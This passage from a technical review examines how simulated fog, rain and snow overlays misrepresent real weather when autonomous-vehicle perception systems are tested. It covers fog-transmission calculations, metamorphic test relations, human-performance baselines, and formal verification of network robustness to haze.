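The evidence is still enough to sort the failures provisionally. The table marks an entry "measured" if someone tested a perception system or sensor in real weather, in a fog chamber or behind real spray, and "inferred" if the entry rests on calculation or simulation.

| Failure | Under realistic conditions | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian detector's score falls in dense fog | Persists, but less than computed fog suggests | Measured in a chamber |
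| Some segmentation models cope worse with snow than others | Persists | Measured, as a ranking only |
| Distant objects disappear before near ones | Persists, but a uniform overlay doesn't show it | Inferred for cameras |
| Near objects disappear in moderate fog | Created by the overlay | Inferred |
| Falling rain disrupts the matching of image features | Mostly created by overdrawn streaks | Small real effect measured, excess inferred |
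| Steering jumps because the effect flickers between frames | Probably created by the overlay | Inferred |
| The wrong model looks better for night driving | Brightening overlays miss the difficulty | Measured, as a ranking only |
| Sensor noise hides objects of faint contrast | Missed by overlays and the depth formula | Inferred |
| A lidar detector reports ghost objects in spray | Missed by every camera overlay | Measured |

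For fog overlays, a short calculation helps to separate the failures that may be real from those that the overlay created. At severity 3, the ImageNet-C fog keeps about 29 percent of the contrast at every distance. Real fog reduces an object's contrast to that level when exp(−3d/V) = 0.29, which gives V = 2.4d. If a detector loses an object at this setting, the failure becomes plausible only when the visibility is less than about 2.4 times the object's distance:

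| Distance of the missed object | Failure plausible in visibility below |
|---|---|
| 10 m | 24 m |
| 25 m | 60 m |
| 50 m | 120 m |
| 100 m | 240 m |

A detector might really miss the pedestrian at 50 metres in the fog used in earlier examples, where visibility is 100 metres. A miss at 10 metres under the overlay is weak evidence of failure in any but the most extreme fog, because a pedestrian that close would keep 82 percent of their contrast in fog with a visibility of 150 metres. But anything beyond about 62 metres in that fog keeps less contrast than under the overlay, so a detector that passes the overlay test may still miss it.

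These limits assume that the object and its background are equally far away and that contrast alone determines whether the detector succeeds. A dark pedestrian in front of a distant building may stand out better in fog than in clear air. Cloud patterns in the overlay can also confuse a detector for reasons unrelated to contrast. The table is therefore more useful for ruling out failures than for confirming them.

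The evidence for the rain entries is weaker. Heavy real rain hardly affected feature matching in the Tübingen recordings, so a program that breaks down as soon as simulated streaks appear is probably reacting to their shape or brightness. Losses were much larger in rainy nuScenes images, which had no visible streaks. A streak test could therefore fail a detector that works well in falling rain, or pass one that fails on a wet street after the rain has stopped.

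Physics-based models can produce failures that would not occur in real weather. Hahner's lidar fog program removes dark coats and reflective road signs at the same distance, although a real lidar would detect the sign from farther away. If a lidar detector misses a sign 40 metres away in simulated fog with a visibility of 50 metres, this simplification may be the cause. Tests that use the depth formula can miss real failures at night, because the formula leaves out headlight halos that could hide a pedestrian.

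Other failures can't yet be placed in any of these groups. ORB-SLAM2 returned no usable path under the snow overlay at any severity, which might reveal a real weakness in snowfall or only trouble with dense white specks. Lane detection under lying snow can't be placed because most programs that simulate snow leave the road bare. For lidar, experiments show that simulated fog and snow are realistic enough to help training a little, but not whether a car that disappears from a simulated scan would also disappear from a real one.

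## What a weather test can require of a perception system

A detector that misses a pedestrian in simulated fog has failed only if the image still contained enough of the pedestrian to find. Many weather tests leave out this condition. *TigAug* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests software that locates traffic lights and identifies their colour. Its metamorphic relation requires the same output whatever weather or camera effect is added. The fog comes from imgaug at severity 2, which does not account for how far away objects are. The detectors' mAP fell by 39.8 percent over all the changes, which also include moving and recolouring lights. This figure does not show how many of the missed lights would have been visible in real weather.

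*nn-dependability-kit*, a 2018 paper on engineering tools for driving networks, calls a traffic-sign network robust against haze and fog because the altered images barely lowered its confidence. Such a result means little unless the fog's density is known, since almost any network tolerates thin enough fog.

### The point at which a miss becomes excusable

Suppose the pedestrian is 60 metres away in fog with a visibility of 50 metres. The transmission is exp(−3 × 60/50), or 2.7 percent, so a difference of 100 grey levels between pedestrian and background shrinks to about 3 levels. Shot noise in the camera from the earlier noise example varies each pixel by about 2.3 levels. A 50 percent white overlay leaves a difference of 50 levels whether the pedestrian is 60 or 600 metres away, so there is no distance beyond which the overlay would excuse a miss.

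In the Shanghai fog chamber, details disappeared when their contrast fell below about three times the noise, which here means 7 levels. An object that differs from its background by C levels in clear air reaches this threshold at the distance

r = (V/3) × ln(C/7)

| Visibility V | Visible range, strong contrast (C = 100) | Visible range, weak contrast (C = 20) |
|---|---|---|
| 150 m | 133 m | 52 m |
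| 100 m | 89 m | 35 m |
| 50 m | 44 m | 17 m |

These ranges apply to details about one pixel wide, but a detector can combine pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a person 1.7 metres tall and half a metre wide covers about 236 pixels at 60 metres. Averaging over those pixels reduces the noise from 2.3 to 0.15 levels, so in principle the silhouette stays detectable up to about 84 metres. This assumes even fog and an even background, but a real fog bank can contain pale patches that differ by a level or two. The practical limit for this pedestrian is therefore between 44 and 84 metres, and one can't tell from the physics alone whether a miss at 60 metres is a fault.

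### Relations for degraded images

The simplest fix is to require unchanged output only within a stated visible range. *A ROS2 based Human-In-The-Loop Framework for UAV Search and Rescue Operations* (2026) builds such a range into its simulated sensor data by removing every depth-camera return from beyond the visibility distance. People signal to a drone from 1 to 10 metres away, in fog with visibility as low as 5 metres. The paper defines visibility as the distance at which transmission falls to 2 percent, so its "50-metre" fog would leave 0.9 percent of the contrast at 60 metres, compared with 2.7 percent if the threshold were 5 percent.

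A test that requires unchanged outputs also needs a tolerance. According to *Generating Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems* (2025), which tests vehicles that share their lidar data, requiring equal outputs raises many false alarms because detected boxes shift slightly.

Even with a tolerance, a test that requires detection out to 44 metres will wrongly fail a detector that misses a dark coat against a dark road at 30 metres, where only 3 of 20 levels remain. It will also wrongly pass a detector that finds nobody beyond 44 metres, although a better one might find the pedestrian at 60 metres.

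On the road, a visible range helps only if the car can measure how thick the fog is. Several engineers whom Habibullah and colleagues interviewed similarly wanted the system to detect when it leaves its operational design domain, the set of conditions its makers designed it for.

Testers can also require that the **detection range not grow as fog thickens**. They add fog of increasing density to one scene and record the farthest pedestrian the detector finds at each density. A sound detector can fail this test when a dark pedestrian stands in front of a dark building, because the pedestrian may become detectable only after fog has whitened the building. In the FogDrive tests by Panwar and colleagues, the share of vehicles found rose from 63.8 percent in light fog to 67.3 percent in moderate fog, while precision fell from 82.6 to 77.3 percent. But each density had its own detector, so the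 comparison doesn't show that any single detector found more vehicles as the fog thickened.

A detector whose range drops from 80 metres to 5 in the slightest haze passes this test. Testers can catch it by adding a lower limit on detection range. The visible range r is proportional to the visibility V, so halving V should not reduce the detection range by much more than half.

A third relation requires **reported uncertainty to rise as information is lost**. A detector can fail this test by staying confident about a pedestrian 5 metres away, even though that confidence is justified in most fogs. It can also pass by lowering its confidence for every pale picture, including a clear view of a white wall. In addition, a missed pedestrian has no box and so no confidence value, which means an empty road and a hidden road produce the same output. The system would have to report separately the distance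 to which it can see reliably. *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (2026) examines a related ability by measuring the accuracy, confidence and abstention of vision-language models at graded visibilities.

Testers also need to measure the lost information. Transmission at the object's distance is a more direct measure than general image quality, which is a poor one. Panwar and colleagues compared three methods of removing fog from pictures. Pictures treated with the dark channel method had the lowest structural similarity to the clear originals, lower even than the untreated foggy pictures, yet detection on them was the best or joint best at every fog density.

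For cars with several sensors, the requirement can be **agreement between sensors in the same weather**. The test must then apply the same visibility to every sensor, as in the tests by Venkatachalam and colleagues. But sensors that work correctly can still disagree. If the high-contrast pedestrian stands 40 metres away in 50-metre visibility, the camera still receives 9 of the 100 levels, above the threshold of 7, while in Hahner's lidar model the fog's echo hides objects beyond about 36 metres. Requiring agreement here would fail a correct system. It would also pass a system in which both sensors miss a pedestrian at 60 metres, because they agree that the road is empty. Testers should therefore require agreement only at distances where both sensors can still detect the object.

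Some testers check the driving instead. One relation in *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) requires a car to slow down when day changes to night. A similar rule for fog would pass a car that slows from 100 to 95 km/h when it can see 44 metres ahead. With one second of reaction time and braking at 5 metres per second squared, a car can stop within 44 metres only if it is travelling at about 60 km/h or less. For the low-contrast pedestrian, visible at 17 metres, the limit is 32 km/h. Testers can use the visibility distances from a physics-based model to set a maximum speed, rather than only requiring the car to slow down.

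### What people can still recognise

Human performance could set the limit where physics leaves it open. Hu, Salay and colleagues propose in *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance* that a detector should tolerate any change that leaves human perception unaffected. Each requirement specifies a change, the range of strengths that people tolerate, and what should happen to each output. For example, if the picture shifts sideways, the bounding boxes should shift with it, but the labels should stay the same.

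One test of the detector YOLOv4 used noise too weak for people to see. With the noise added, the detector mistook a street sign for a traffic light and found a car it had missed in the original image. The test's rule counts both changes as violations because it forbids new detections as well as lost ones, even though finding the car is an improvement.

*If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) measured how much an image can change before people get worse at recognizing what it shows. About 2,000 participants saw pictures for a fifth of a second each and decided whether they contained a car. The study applied eight kinds of change, including frost, brightness and contrast, and rated the visible change from 0 to 1 with an index of how much visual information survives. It set the limit for each kind of change where human accuracy dropped significantly. The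 paper requires that, up to that limit, a model be at least as accurate on the changed images as on the originals. A second version compares only the model's predictions before and after the change, so it needs no labels.

For frost, the limit was 0.84 on ImageNet photographs but 0.61 on the 32-by-32-pixel images of CIFAR-10, so engineers can't transfer a limit from one kind of image to another. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to 14 image changes and 7,718 participants. No model matched people over the whole range of strengths.

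Neither experiment included fog. Both also rate the change to the picture as a whole, which suits frost better than fog, because fog can leave the foreground clear while it hides the pedestrian at 60 metres. Measuring human limits with an overlay could make matters worse. Pretto, Bresciani and colleagues (2012), in *Foggy perception slows us down*, asked ten experienced drivers in a simulator to hold given speeds without a speed display:

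| View | Average speed |
|---|---|
| Clear | 85 km/h |
| Severe fog, contrast falling with distance | 71 km/h |
| Uniform overlay with the same overall contrast | 101 km/h |

Drivers slowed down in the fog and sped up under the overlay, even though both views had the same average contrast. The task was judging speed, not recognising objects, but the result shows that human data collected with an overlay can be wrong even about the direction of fog's effect.

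Real fog misleads people too, and *The foggy effect of egocentric distance in a nonverbal paradigm* lists overestimated distance as one of the usual explanations for risky driving in fog. Human recognition is a sensible minimum for detecting a pedestrian, but a car shouldn't pass a test if it misjudges the pedestrian's distance as badly as a driver does. Human recognition is also too lenient a standard for systems with radar, which can detect vehicles that people can't see.

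### Proofs over a range of fog

A tester can try only a finite number of fog densities, and the detector may fail at a density between them. *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with rotation. A network that classifies a picture correctly at 30 degrees and at 30.00009 degrees may still fail at an angle in between. Formal verification replaces tests of individual values with one proof that covers every value in a range.

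A picture with a million pixel values is a point in a million-dimensional space. Uniform haze mixes every pixel with the same colour, so as the haze thickens, the point moves along a straight line toward a plain picture of that colour. In depth-based fog, with the depth map and airlight fixed, each pixel approaches the airlight at a rate that depends on its distance, so the point follows a curve. One number sets the position on each path, the opacity ε for the line and the extinction coefficient β for the curve.

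A proof that covers the straight line between a clear image and a foggy one doesn't cover the images produced as fog gradually thickens. Halfway along the line to fog with 75-metre visibility, an object 10 metres away has the contrast it would have in 167-metre visibility, while one 50 metres away has the contrast it would have in 265-metre visibility, so no single fog density would produce that image.

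For a range of β, the two ends give the bounds of each pixel, because a pixel moves steadily toward the airlight. Take the coat and wall from the earlier examples, both 50 metres away, with an airlight of 0.8:

| Surface | Clear | β = 0.02 (visibility 150 m) | β = 0.04 (visibility 75 m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coat | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| Wall | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.76 |

The wall is brighter than the coat at every density in this range. But a verifier that treats the pixels independently also allows a coat at 0.72 in front of a wall at 0.69, which reverses the contrast, and a coat and wall both at 0.70, which makes the pedestrian vanish. No uniform fog could produce either combination. A proof that covers all these combinations is still valid for fog, but a detector that works in every possible fog can easily fail on combinations that fog can't produce.

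Mohapatra and colleagues avoid this by placing the formula for the change in front of the network as an extra layer, so the verifier varies one number and all the pixels change together. For changes of colour, brightness, contrast and rotation, this proved ranges 100 to 1,000 times as large as independent pixel bounds did. The method also works for other physical effects. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026), which concerns networks that send images by radio, placed a model of signal fading in front of the receiving network and certified 192 cases, compared with 19 for independent intervals.

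Depth-based fog needs one more step, because many verifiers handle only straight-line functions and the fog formula contains an exponential. A verifier can enclose the exponential between a chord above it and a tangent below. For the surfaces at 50 metres, a single chord from β = 0.02 to 0.04 overstates the transmission by up to 0.029. Splitting the range into four equal parts reduces the largest error to 0.003 but requires four proofs instead of one.

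### Haze and fog proofs so far

*DeepCert* (Paterson, Wu and colleagues, 2021) verified the robustness of small networks to uniform haze on 32-by-32-pixel pictures of German speed-limit signs. It used Marabou, a program that either proves a property of a network or finds a counterexample. For the same sign, one network tolerated haze up to ε = 0.451 and another only up to 0.225, although both tolerated independent pixel changes of up to 0.002. If the sign was 20 metres away, these haze limits correspond to visibilities of about 100 and 235 metres. Uniform haze is a reasonable model here because a close-up of a sign shows a surface at nearly one distance from the camera.

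For all 30 signs checked, ordinary testing found the same limits as the proof, but on CIFAR-10 it missed a failure. A network with 49 percent accuracy recognised a truck in clear air, classified it as a car from ε = 0.0723, recognised the truck again at 0.18 and classified it as a bird at 0.365. The test found only the last failure because it halves the interval at each step. After an error at 0.5 and a correct answer at 0.25, it tested nothing below 0.25. Such a search works only if recognition, once lost, never returns as the haze thickens. The relation about detection range depends on the same assumption.

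Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, used a neural network to generate the fog. They trained it on examples made with the ImageNet-C corruption code, so the fog doesn't vary with distance. The classifier had two convolution layers of three filters each, followed by layers of 25 and 10 units, for a total of a few thousand parameters. Out of 100 correctly classified CIFAR-10 pictures, they certified 84, 64 and 11 as they widened the range of fog. The classifier wouldn't necessarily fail on the other pictures, since the verifier stopped after 20 minutes on each.

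Researchers can also use proofs to repair a network. In *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021) repaired a network of 88,010 parameters that classified 96.5 percent of clear handwritten digits correctly but only 19.5 percent of foggy ones. They drew a straight line from each of 100 clear digits to a foggy version of it and changed one layer so that the network was provably correct at every point on every line. This type of network is linear between certain breakpoints, so correct answers at 16,024 points guaranteed correct answers everywhere else on the lines.

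Accuracy on other foggy digits rose to 65.5 percent, while accuracy on clear ones fell by 5.9 points. The best ordinary retraining reached 79.5 percent on foggy digits and lost only 3.2 points on clear ones, but it provided no guarantee. The proof covers only the fog on those 100 digits.

These networks are far smaller than driving detectors, which typically have millions of parameters and also output bounding boxes. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) reports that the benchmark for real-world changes still joined an image generator to a classifier of handwritten digits. The change it tested was a slant rather than weather.

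### What such a proof covers

Suppose a verifier proved that a full-size detector finds the pedestrian at 50 metres for every β from 0.02 to 0.04. The proof would cover one photograph, one depth map, one airlight value and one version of the network. *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* notes that only the product of β and distance enters the formula. If every distance in the depth map were 20 percent too short, placing the pedestrian at 40 metres, the proof would therefore cover visibilities from 94 to 188 metres instead of 75 to 150. Errors that vary across the picture are worse, because the computed curve then matches no uniform fog.

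The proof would hold on a real road only to the extent that the formula matches real conditions. It would not cover patchy fog, headlight halos or camera noise. Engineers could allow for noise by also letting each pixel vary by a few levels around the curve, but this brings back some of the impossible pictures and makes the proof harder.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee is only as good as the network that generates the fog. When a proof fails and the verifier produces a counterexample image, they recommend inspecting it to find out whether the classifier or the fog model is at fault. A successful proof produces no image to inspect, so engineers have to check the fog model separately against photographs of real fog.
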